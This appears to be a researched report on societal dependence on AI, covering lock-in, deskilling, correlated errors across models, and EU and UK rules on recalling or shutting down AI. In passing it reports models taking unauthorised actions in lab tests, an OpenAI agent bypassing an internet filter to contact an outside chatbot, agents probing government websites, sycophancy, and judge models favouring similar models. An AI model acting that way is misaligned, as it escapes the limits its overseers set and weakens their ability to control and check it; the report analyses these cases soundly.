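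### A model in which nobody wants to stop first

Even people who worry about their skills may keep delegating to AI if everyone else does. Hila (2026) describes this in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* as a conflict between each user's interests and those of users as a group.

Hila sets out five strategies for using AI. People may use its answers as material for their own reasoning, develop ideas with it over several turns, check its work before using it, check only when the stakes are high, or accept its work with little scrutiny. The conflict is between people who check AI's work carefully and people who simply accept it.

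Two clinics that compete for patients can face a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of individually sensible choices that leave everyone worse off. If both check every letter, each gains 3. If one stops checking, it saves time and gains 4, while the other falls behind and gains 1. If neither checks, errors spread and each gains 2. Each clinic gains one more by not checking, whatever the other does, so both stop and end up with 2 instead of 3.

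Hila then adapts Arthur's account of lock-in, in which a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it:

value to each user = quality ÷ cost + r × number of users

Here r is what each user gains when one more person works in the same way. Arthur assumed that a technology does not get worse as more people use it. Hila assumes that beyond some level of adoption, quality falls, because errors spread and people become worse at spotting them. Suppose r is 0.1, and quality divided by cost is 10 when ten clinics use AI but only 4 when a hundred do. The value to each clinic rises from 11 (10 + 0.1 × 10) to 14 (4 + 0.1 × 100). The clinics then have more reason to stay with AI, even though its quality relative to cost has fallen by more than half.

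Hila offers no data for this decline in quality, and quality might instead rise if AI improves faster than people's checking gets worse. Two of the Korean students gave some evidence for the social pressure. One said that people who don't use AI are the only ones who lose out, and the other said his professor had told him to use it to get paperwork over with. These remarks fit the model, but they come from only two people and don't show whether the work was any worse.

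Lock-in of this kind would also have different effects if every clinic had to give up AI at once. A clinic that gives it up alone becomes slower than its competitors, whereas in a general withdrawal no clinic gains an advantage. Patients would still be affected, since all the clinics would be slower and their staff might be out of practice.

Hila doesn't think lock-in is inevitable. A lasting minority of users may keep checking AI output, and institutions could audit the results or require people to disclose their use of AI. If AI were withdrawn, the users who kept checking would probably matter most, because they would still know what the work should look like.

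### What organisations lose

Working without AI takes enough people and a way to organise them, as well as individual skill. Suppose five doctors at a clinic each write 40 letters a day with AI, which covers the 200 the clinic needs to send. Without AI, each manages only 20, even if they have lost none of their skill, so the backlog grows by 100 letters a day and reaches 2,000 after 20 working days. The clinic used to have two typists who could each write 50 letters a day, enough to close the gap, but it didn't replace them when they left because AI had made them unnecessary.

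Procedures can disappear in the same way. Before the clinic had the software, a nurse might have read every test result and then passed it to the typists. Now the software reads the results and flags the urgent ones. If the clinic loses the software, the doctors can write letters by hand, but nobody has the job of noticing which patients need one that day. The clinic may also have scrapped its paper forms or the older program that stored its templates.

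Given time and money, an organisation can rebuild most of what it needs to work without AI. One clinic that loses its AI can hire typists from an agency or borrow forms from a neighbouring clinic. If every clinic in the country loses AI in the same week, they all compete for the same few typists, and none has forms to lend. Some Pentagon staff could go back to Excel after losing Claude because Excel was still available and they still knew how to use it. An organisation's experience of losing one provider therefore doesn't show how it would cope if everyone lost AI.

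Shared resources can shrink too. According to research cited by Kreitmeir and Raschky, the spread of ChatGPT reduced the use of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. A programmer who lost AI could still read the old answers, but a new question might go unanswered because fewer people visit the site, and no individual or company could fix that alone.

Park and colleagues' model includes an allowance, ε, for people who start from nothing. They suggest that training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships would raise ε, and in the model raising it from 0.01 to 0.25 cuts the recovery time from 77.8 units to 28. It is plausible that these resources would speed recovery, since a trainee with a manual and a teacher will learn faster than one without. But the size of the effect is a guess, because they chose the values of ε rather than measuring them in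 any organisation.

None of the studies above followed an organisation that had rebuilt its work around AI and then had to give it up. The loss to such an organisation may be larger than the loss from individual deskilling, at least in the first months, because a skilled doctor can't make up for missing colleagues by working faster.

### Are the lost skills missed?

Many people would argue that every useful tool makes some skill unnecessary, and that the tool is usually worth the loss. After four days without AI, one graduate student in the Korean study decided that learning to code was not worth her time, because she was a researcher and not a developer. If she spends that time on better experiments instead, she may be more capable overall.

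Park and colleagues tried to allow for this by giving their simulated people a second skill. When AI took over the first skill and people spent all the time they saved on the second, their total ability rose slightly. When AI was good at both, both skills collapsed. They also count calculators as safe, because a calculator replaces only arithmetic. The first result supports the reply for tools that do one job. The second result depends on an assumption, built into the equations, that people would let both skills go.

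People also adapt after a withdrawal. Italians found ways round the ban within days, and the Korean participants set priorities and turned to other people for help. In a general withdrawal, people would have no foreign server to connect to, but they would have more time to adjust and a strong reason to relearn the skills that mattered. Experienced workers would probably recover first. Beginners would need teachers who had learned without AI, and their number falls as people retire.

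The graduate student's decision makes sense as long as she can go on using AI, and the same is true of a clinic. In the earlier example, deskilling increased the clinic's loss by 20 a month if all three models were gone, and there was a 0.5% chance each month of a shared event that removed them all. The expected extra loss is only 0.1 a month, so the clinic would be right not to spend much on keeping its staff in practice. But if every clinic makes the same choice, the shared event hits all of them in the same month, and patients can't go to another clinic whose staff can still work without AI.

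## What if the fault is shared by all current models?

A clinic that finds a fault in its AI model can escape it by switching models only if the new one doesn't share it. Suppose a fault lowers the value of model A's letters from 100 to 90 a month. If model B lacks the fault and its letters are worth 96, the clinic should switch. But if A, B and C all have the fault and each loses 10, A is still the best of them. The clinic can then avoid the fault only by having its staff write the letters unaided, which is worth 60, so it will probably keep using A. A shared fault is therefore harder to get rid of, and people have more reason to tolerate it. If most of the harm falls on patients, the clinic may tolerate it for too long.

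### One version or every provider

Sycophancy can be a fault of one version or of every provider's models. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compares three generations of Google's Gemini models. On its scale, average sycophancy rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0. Someone using generation 2.5 could avoid the increase by switching to generation 2.0 or 3.0. OpenAI similarly ended GPT-4o's worst flattery by rolling back an update.

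But no switch would have removed sycophancy. Every model tested in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gave people more points in support of their view than against it, and there was no significant trend after 2024. A company that knows only that its model flatters people can't tell how much switching would help until it runs the same test on the replacement.

In 2026 several laboratories disclosed that their own models had taken unauthorised actions during tests, so a customer who switches laboratories can't assume that the problem will go away. But the disclosures don't establish a common cause. Similar training may have given the models the same fault, or the laboratories may have made similar mistakes in setting up their tests. To find out, researchers would have to give several companies' models the same test, then check whether one change in training stops the behaviour in all of them.

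### How often models make the same mistake

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both had chosen the same wrong answer.

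| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Choosing a model from a different company reduced shared errors only a little. Other things being equal, two models from the same company shared wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often than two from different companies on Hugging Face, and 2.2 points more often on Helm. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

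More accurate models also agreed more when they were wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This is a problem for anyone who plans to use one company's AI to check another's.

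Random guessing is a low baseline, though, because some wrong answers are tempting, and two students who have never met might choose the same one. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) repeated the comparison in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, adjusting for each question's difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. One of the three also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.

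However, Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions in it look hard, and the calculation attributes the models' shared failure to the difficulty of the questions. When they included only OpenAI's models, those models seemed almost unrelated, and the similarity appeared only after they added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues concede that they can't tell which explanation is right.

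The reason two models fail together may not matter to a hospital choosing a backup. If both misread the same hard scans, the second gives no protection on those scans. The cause matters much more to someone who wants to replace the paradigm, since a new kind of AI might misread hard scans as well.

The choice of backup model may still matter. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten sets of questions. They estimated how differently two models write by compressing their replies together, since texts with shared patterns compress to a smaller file. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, excess agreement on wrong answers averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different. Choosing dissimilar models might therefore cut the excess agreement by about half.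 Tieman and Markou accounted for some wrong answers being tempting, but not for some questions being harder than others, so part of the objection from Jo and colleagues also applies here.

Software offers a more practical test, because researchers can run several programs side by side and take the majority output. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. The programs' average reliability was 0.88. Taking the majority output of five programs raised this to 0.91, a gain 44% as large as independent failures would have allowed. The stronger models in this study failed in more distinctive ways, the opposite of what Kim and Goel found, so it is unclear whether models' mistakes are becoming more alike as AI improves. The trend may depend on the task, and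 several of the twelve models were small or old.

People make shared mistakes too. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers worked separately on the same missile-launch program, and their versions failed together more often than chance would explain. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million test cases, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. Many of the programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

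Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But more than half of the original average came from one bad program, which failed 10,469 times and which two better programs can always outvote. Voting helped much less with the errors that programs shared. When the programs are ranked from best to worst, the one 95% of the way down the list had 429 failures, and the group at the same position in a ranking of the groups had 419.

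### When everyone chooses the same algorithm

Organisations can also create a shared fault by all choosing the same system. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even when the shared system doesn't fail.

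In their example, two firms hire one person each, choosing in random order and taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rely on its own recruiters or on an algorithm that ranks candidate A first and C second. If one firm's recruiters prefer candidate B and the other firm uses the algorithm, the firms hire B and A. If both use the algorithm, they hire A and C, and B gets no job even if B is better than C.

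Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Recruiters rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. With the Mallows model, a standard formula for ranking errors, the average value of a firm's hire is:

| This firm uses | The other firm uses its recruiters | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiters | 6.21 | 6.14 |
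| The algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up with 6.18 instead of 6.21. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's recruiters, but when both firms use it, there is no second opinion on any candidate.

The loss in this example is tiny, and some researchers doubt that it is ever large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it analyses. In simulations for *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), firms did best when they shared one ranking pooled from many algorithms, and slightly worse when each firm used a different algorithm. A shared system can therefore work well if it combines algorithms that really differ, but any fault in the pooled ranking still affects every firm.

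An average can also hide what happens to people every system rejects. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuited to the work, since all the firms were filling the same job.

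### A hospital with two suppliers

A hospital might buy AI models from two suppliers to suggest diagnoses from scans. Each model is wrong in 5% of cases. When the two disagree, a radiologist reads the scan, and when they agree, the hospital accepts their answer. The hospital therefore accepts a wrong answer from the models only if both give the same wrong diagnosis.

If the models' faults are independent, the probability that both are wrong is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%. But suppose that the second model is also wrong in 40% of the cases that the first gets wrong. The probability is then 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, or 2%, which is eight times higher. The Helm results give a rough idea of how often two wrong answers match: a third of the time if they are random, and 60% of the time in practice. For every 10,000 scans, this gives:

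| | Independent faults | Overlapping faults |
|---|---|---|
| First model wrong | 500 | 500 |
| Both models wrong | 25 | 200 |
| Both wrong with the same diagnosis | 8 | 120 |

The second supplier is still worth having, because it cuts the errors that get through from 500 to 120. But a hospital that assumed the two suppliers' errors were independent would have expected only eight.

Overlapping faults also make the hospital more likely to have to switch off both models at once, just as a single shared fault could force the clinic to withdraw all three of its models. The radiologists would then have to read every scan themselves.

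The 40% in this example is invented, but tests of AI systems on medical cases do find overlapping failures. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems 32 real patient cases, most of them with X-rays. All seven systems failed 11 of the cases. Given how often each system failed, we would expect about six such cases if the failures were independent and every case were equally hard. On one hip X-ray, all seven missed the same second fracture.

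But most of the overlap came from the high failure rate. Two systems got the same pass-or-fail result 74.4% of the time on average, compared with 66.8% if their failures had been independent. Doctors also picked the cases to make the AI fail, so the systems would probably fail less often on a hospital's ordinary patients. The sample is small, and the study comes from FutrBridge, a company that invites AI developers to test their models on its unpublished cases.

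*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test using 200 written radiology questions. When three models voted, all three chose the same wrong answer on 5.9% of the questions. The 34 models in the study were wrong 26.5% of the time on average. If three models with that error rate made errors independently, they would all be wrong on only 1.9% of questions, and would agree on the same wrong answer even less often.

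The hospital could add suppliers and take a majority vote, but the vote can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but voting couldn't show which one. The hospital could instead require all the suppliers' models to agree. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) finds that requiring unanimity lets fewer bad proposals through but rejects more good ones. In the hospital, this would send more scans to the radiologists, so the AI would save them less time.

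There is some evidence that models from different suppliers fail in different ways. In *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek R1 had the same overall failure rate on clinical cases, 7.6%. Gemini was better at recognising rare diseases, and DeepSeek was better at resisting a misleading first impression. But each difference was two answers out of about 70, which could easily be chance.

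### What holds the present paradigm in place

If a fault comes from the approach all current models share, changing suppliers won't remove it. The hospital would have to give up AI for the task or wait for AI that works differently.

Some researchers already want a different approach, though not mainly for safety. Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). The systems he proposes would learn to predict how the physical world behaves, but they also use neural networks, so they would replace only part of the current approach.

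Companies have spent heavily on chips and data centres for the current approach. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Not all of this is for AI, but *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a McKinsey scenario in which AI takes up about 70% of the world's data-centre capacity by 2030. The paper lists path dependence, where early choices constrain later ones, among the ways AI's environmental harm could grow.

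Money already spent can lead a company to keep using an inferior method. Suppose the current method costs 30 a year to run, plus 15 a year for data centres. A safer method would cost 20 a year to run, plus 15 a year for different hardware. A company starting from nothing would choose the safer method, at 35 instead of 45. But a company that already has data centres, and can't sell them or use them for anything else, has spent that money whichever method it chooses. It compares 35 for the safer method with 30 for the current one, and keeps the current one.

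Software and skills have a similar effect. Programmers have written tools for training, testing and running neural networks, and a different kind of AI would need its own. Engineers have spent years learning to work with these networks, and hospital staff have learned how products built on them tend to go wrong. Arthur's increasing returns apply to the tools and the skills.

Expected revenue gives companies another reason to stay. To recover $725 billion over five years, the four companies would have to earn $145 billion a year from that spending, on top of running costs. A company that has promised investors such a return would find it hard to announce that its products have a fault it can't repair.

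The biggest obstacle may be that nobody has a tested alternative. A method that works on small problems may fail on large ones, and trying it at full scale is expensive. Schön and colleagues cite a projection that training a single leading model will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Investors want evidence before they pay for a test of that size, but developers of a new method can't produce that evidence without the money. Persuading rival companies and countries to hold back in the meantime is a separate, political difficulty.

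Switching to a new kind of AI might not end shared faults either. If current models share a mistake because they learned from the same text, a new kind of AI that learned from that text might repeat it. And if every hospital switched, any new fault would again affect all of them at once.

### Could the fault be repaired instead?

These obstacles may be smaller than they look, because much of the equipment could serve other methods. Data-centre buildings, power connections and cooling systems work for almost any kind of computing. AI chips do huge numbers of simple calculations at once, which scientific simulations also need. If the safer method in the example could run on the existing chips, a company would compare 20 with 30 and have good reason to switch. The size of the obstacles therefore depends largely on the alternative. LeCun's systems could probably use most of the existing hardware,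 but software that follows hand-written rules would leave many of the chips idle.

A shared fault may also be repairable without a new paradigm. Wind and colleagues gave the models a clinician's short explanation with each radiology question. Average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1%, and the share of answers that could seriously harm a patient fell from 12.0% to 2.6%. The models had not changed, so most of these errors came from missing information rather than an inability to use it.

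But the clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote the explanations, so this is the most that better information could achieve. More realistic methods helped much less. When software looked up each question on a radiology reference site, accuracy reached 76.0% and dangerous errors fell to 9.6%. A more elaborate search raised accuracy to 78.1%, but 10.3% of answers were still dangerous.

No one yet knows which shared faults would persist despite every attempt at repair. If several laboratories spent years trying different data and training methods and the same fault kept recurring, that would be good evidence that the paradigm causes it. The studies of shared errors can't provide this evidence, because they measure how often models fail together without testing repairs. Even a successful repair may take months. Until then the hospital has no better supplier, so if the fault is too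 dangerous to tolerate, patients need the hospital to have kept enough radiologists who can read scans without AI.

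## What do present laws and company policies require?

A regulator in the European Union can order an AI that a hospital uses to read scans off the market without first checking whether the hospital could read them unaided. The clearest duty to prepare a fallback is in a separate EU law, which requires banks and other financial firms to plan for the loss of a supplier. AI companies' own policies mostly cover what a model can do, how much notice customers get and what happens to the weights.

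### What counts as a recall

The EU's AI Act uses "withdrawal" more narrowly than most people would. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an official online copy of part of the Act, defines it as any measure that aims to keep an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall applies to a system that customers already have, and means returning it to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling it. If a regulator ordered the withdrawal of the clinic's letter-writing software, the vendor would have to stop selling it, but the clinic would lose it only in a recall.

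The distinction between a withdrawal and a recall works best for products that customers keep on their own computers. When a vendor runs the software on its servers, each month of service might count as a new supply, so a withdrawal could have much the same effect as a recall.

The definition of recall refers to systems that "deployers" have received. The clinic is a deployer, but the term excludes people who use AI only in their private lives, such as a man who talks to a companion chatbot at home, so it is unclear how the definition would apply to a product with only private users.

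### Stopping one system

The European Commission's *Article 14* applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, and requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them. The person overseeing a system must be able to override its output, decide not to use it in any situation, and halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. Providers must also help that person stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, these duties begin on 2 December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for another.

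A safe state is a condition of the machine, so scan-reading software can halt safely while 300 scans wait for a radiologist. The article requires the provider to supply the stop button, but it doesn't require the hospital to have anyone who can do the work after the software stops. A radiologist who knows that nobody can read those 300 scans may also hesitate to press the button, so dependence on the software can weaken the safeguard even when the button works.

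The article comes closest to protecting human ability in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work. The rule keeps people in practice at checking matches, but probably not at finding a face without the system.

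National regulators in the EU can order an AI system off the market. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 79* (European Commission), a regulator must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the regulator finds that the system breaks the Act's rules, it must require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't do enough, the regulator must impose its own restrictions. Other EU countries and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case involves a practice that the Act prohibits. This power applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*.

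The procedure doesn't require the regulator to find out what users would do without the system. The regulator could consider this when choosing between a correction and a recall, since the article calls for "appropriate" action. It must also pay particular attention to risks to vulnerable groups. The article refers to risks from the AI system, such as the harm a companion app might do to its lonely users, but doesn't mention risks from losing it, such as the harm those users might suffer if the app suddenly closed.

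In fifteen working days, the clinic's vendor might be able to put another model into its software if it had already tested one, but a hospital could not recruit and train radiologists.

The Act covers some harm from losing AI. Its definition of a serious incident includes a malfunction that leads to a death, or to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A breakdown of the hospital's AI could qualify if it caused a patient's death. A shutdown that a regulator ordered probably would not, because nothing would have malfunctioned.

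These orders also deal with one system at a time, so if the hospital's two suppliers share a fault, the regulator has to build a case against each. A partial exception is that a regulator that imposes its own restrictions must tell the other countries whether the problem came from shortcomings in the technical standards that companies follow to show compliance. This might reveal a shared fault, because a flawed standard could affect every product built to it. But if two models make the same mistake because they learned from the same text, there may be nothing wrong with the standard.

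### Recalling a general-purpose model

A national order against the vendor's letter-writing software would not stop other vendors' products from running the same model. The Act provides a separate power over general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and may be used in many products.

The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", to request that the provider of such a model comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the article uses the word "request", Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a power to require these measures, with removal from the market as the most extreme. The power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*.

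Before requesting anything, the Commission's AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. A provider could therefore avoid a recall by promising, for example, a new filter, and its customers would keep the model.

As worded, the article sets a stricter condition for risk reduction than for recall. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The clause on withdrawal and recall doesn't repeat that condition and requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. In practice the Commission would probably want at least as much evidence for a recall, since the provider would likely challenge it.

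Wide use of a model can count in favour of acting, because it makes the model's risks easier to call systemic. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the most advanced general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, rights or society.

Users' dependence could also count against a recall, because the Commission might decide that removing a model hospitals rely on would not be "appropriate". The article doesn't mention dependence or explain how to weigh it.

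The number of people who use a model is a poor guide to how much they depend on it. Suppose 50 million people use model A and could all switch to something similar the same day, while 200 hospitals use model B and would need a year to replace it. Model B would be much harder to withdraw safely, even though it has far fewer users.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model covers models released in any way, including free of charge. The Commission could therefore request the recall of an open-weight model, even though the developer could not carry out the recall.

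### Planning to lose a supplier

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a 2022 EU law, requires financial firms to prepare for losing a technology supplier. According to its preamble, "technology services" should be read broadly to include digital and data services supplied on an ongoing basis. That would probably cover an AI model that a bank uses over the internet.

Suppose a bank uses company A's model to spot fraudulent payments, and this supports a critical or important function. DORA requires the bank to have an exit strategy, according to *Article 28 General principles* (2022), Springlex's unofficial copy of one part of the law. The bank must be able to end the contract without disrupting its business, breaching its legal duties or worsening its service to customers. It has to identify alternatives and plan how to move the work and the data to another provider or bring them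 in-house. It also has to document the plan, test it and review it regularly.

Springlex's *Article 29 Preliminary assessment of ICT concentration risk at entity level* (2022) requires the bank to consider, before it signs a contract, whether company A would be hard to replace and whether the bank would be relying on the same provider for several critical services. Under a similar duty, the Pentagon might have recognized sooner how much it relied on Anthropic.

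DORA doesn't require the bank to plan for losing AI altogether. An exit plan can meet the rule by moving fraud checks from company A to company B or, apparently, to an open-weight model on the bank's own servers. The bank also needs contingency measures to keep its business running, which might include checks by staff, but the article doesn't require it to test whether its staff could check payments without any AI.

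The preamble also recommends that contracts include a mandatory transition period, during which the old supplier keeps providing the service. This would help if company A wanted to drop the bank as a customer, but not if a government ordered company A to stop at once, as the United States did with Fable 5.

DORA also has rules for suppliers that the EU has designated as critical to the financial sector. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, an EU financial authority acts as "Lead Overseer" of each supplier. The overseer can inspect the supplier and recommend changes to its terms of service to avoid single points of failure, meaning parts whose breakdown would stop everything that relies on them.

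The overseer can impose daily penalties of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a supplier with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, that is up to €1 million a day, or roughly €180 million over six months. But these penalties are for refusing information, inspections or progress reports, so a supplier that honestly reported ignoring a recommendation would not seem to owe them.

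If a provider resists an inspection, national authorities may be able to make financial firms end their contracts with it. Each firm would then lose access to that provider and rely on its exit plan for protection.

Under DORA, the overseer must also try to minimise disruption to customers outside finance, such as a hospital that uses the same supplier as the bank. Before it issues a recommendation, it must give the supplier 30 days to provide evidence of the likely effect on those customers. DORA therefore explicitly treats other people's dependence as a reason for caution, which the AI Act's articles on recall do not.

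### A British proposal for an emergency shutdown

In 2026, members of both houses of the British Parliament proposed a power that could remove many AI systems at once. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, put forward the first version as an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) lists 11 supporters, including Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs. Sobel worked on the proposal with a campaign group, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

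The amendment would let the government give a minister the power to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped compromise important computer systems and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Such risks include large-scale disruption to essential services and severe, large-scale harm to human life.

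Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the amendment among those before the Commons on 16 June. The Commons evidently didn't add it to the bill, because two members of the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron, then proposed much the same clause there. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), which covers amendments tabled up to 21 August, includes their clause as a proposal, with no decision recorded.

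The Lords version applies only to AI systems "deployed on a substantial scale", meaning that a substantial number of people in the UK, or the operators of essential services, can use them. The more widely a system is used, the more dangerous it is to shut down. If hospitals relied on it, switching it off could itself cause the large-scale disruption to essential services that the power is meant to prevent. The clause doesn't require the minister to weigh the risk of a shutdown against the risk of leaving the system on.

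Data-centre operators and AI companies would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and hold regular emergency exercises. These would test whether a company could receive an order safely and carry it out, but not whether a hospital could manage afterwards. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. In the Commons version, an affected operator could apply to the High Court for compensation, but the clause gives no such right to a hospital that lost its AI.

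Shutting down a data centre might also remove much more than AI, since the same building may run a hospital's booking system. But it might not remove a capability class, because users could switch to models that run in other countries. The power could cover several providers, but how much AI people lost would depend on which buildings and systems the minister chose.

ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports an argument that Britain also needs to rely less on foreign technology. Doing so would protect Britain from another government's decision, but it would not help if British models had the same fault as foreign ones.

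### What AI companies have promised

OpenAI and Anthropic both have frameworks for dangerous abilities that apply mainly to individual models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes "High" and "Critical" levels for abilities such as hacking. On 1 September 2026 the company named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The level depends on what a model can do, so a model that a thousand people use could get the same rating as one that half the country's hospitals rely on.

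Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. This has some logic, since a pause by one company removes less danger if another has a similar model. But the condition concerns what competitors can build and does not address whether customers could manage without Anthropic's model.

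Retirement notices give customers time to prepare. For GPT-4o, OpenAI gave developers 92 days' notice of the API shutdown, about six times as long as ChatGPT users got. OpenAI also recommends replacements, but they may not work for a particular customer.

Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its public models, so it could bring a retired model back. But it has not promised to do so, and stored weights don't help a clinic whose software stops working when a model is retired. The promise seems compatible with a recall under the AI Act, since disabling a model doesn't require deleting it.

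### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

A company can also withdraw a function and leave the model in place. Tool use, for example, lets a model take actions such as searching the web or running code. If the clinic's model lost this function, it could still write a letter from a doctor's notes but could not look up the patient's next appointment.

OpenAI announced a pause of this kind in September 2026, after an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. According to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026), the company said it was pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

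Inference means running a trained model, so OpenAI's wording could include running models for customers. But the press described a pause in training, which customers would not notice, and it isn't clear that any customers lost tool use. Any who did could probably have moved to a less capable OpenAI model or to a competitor.

It is also unclear whether the pause has ended. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. By November it had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, ready to become ChatGPT's default, but it may have trained that model before the pause.

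### Dependence on a whole class

None of these laws and policies requires anyone to measure how much people depend on a capability class across all its providers. DORA comes closest because it requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts and the functions these support. Supervisors could in principle combine the registers to find out how many banks use AI for fraud checks, but the rules focus on reliance on particular suppliers.

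Suppose 100 banks use AI to spot fraud. Four companies each supply 25 of the banks, and every bank has a tested plan to switch to one of the other three companies. Each bank can replace its supplier, and no supplier serves more than a quarter of the banks, but all 100 plans would fail on the same day if a shared fault forced all four companies to withdraw their models.

Governments often lack even basic figures on how much they depend on particular suppliers. In the June debate Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, complained that the British government doesn't track how much it depends on Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, although she had been asking for seven years. To measure its dependence on AI as a whole, the government would also need to know which tasks staff could still do without any AI supplier.

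| Rule or policy | Level | Who can act, and when | Must anyone show a working fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, stop function (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Product: one high-risk system | The person overseeing it, in any particular situation | No, only that the system can halt safely |
| AI Act, national orders | Product: one AI system | A national regulator, if a risky system breaks the Act's rules | No |
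| AI Act, general-purpose models | Model | The European Commission, where necessary and appropriate | No |
| DORA, exit strategies | Provider | A financial firm, when a supplier fails, gets worse or has to go | Yes, for critical or important functions |
| DORA, critical suppliers | Provider | National authorities, which may make firms end contracts if a supplier resists inspection | Only through each firm's exit strategy |
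| UK amendment (proposal) | Data centres and widely used AI systems | A minister, in an emergency with a catastrophic risk | No, though companies must rehearse the shutdown |
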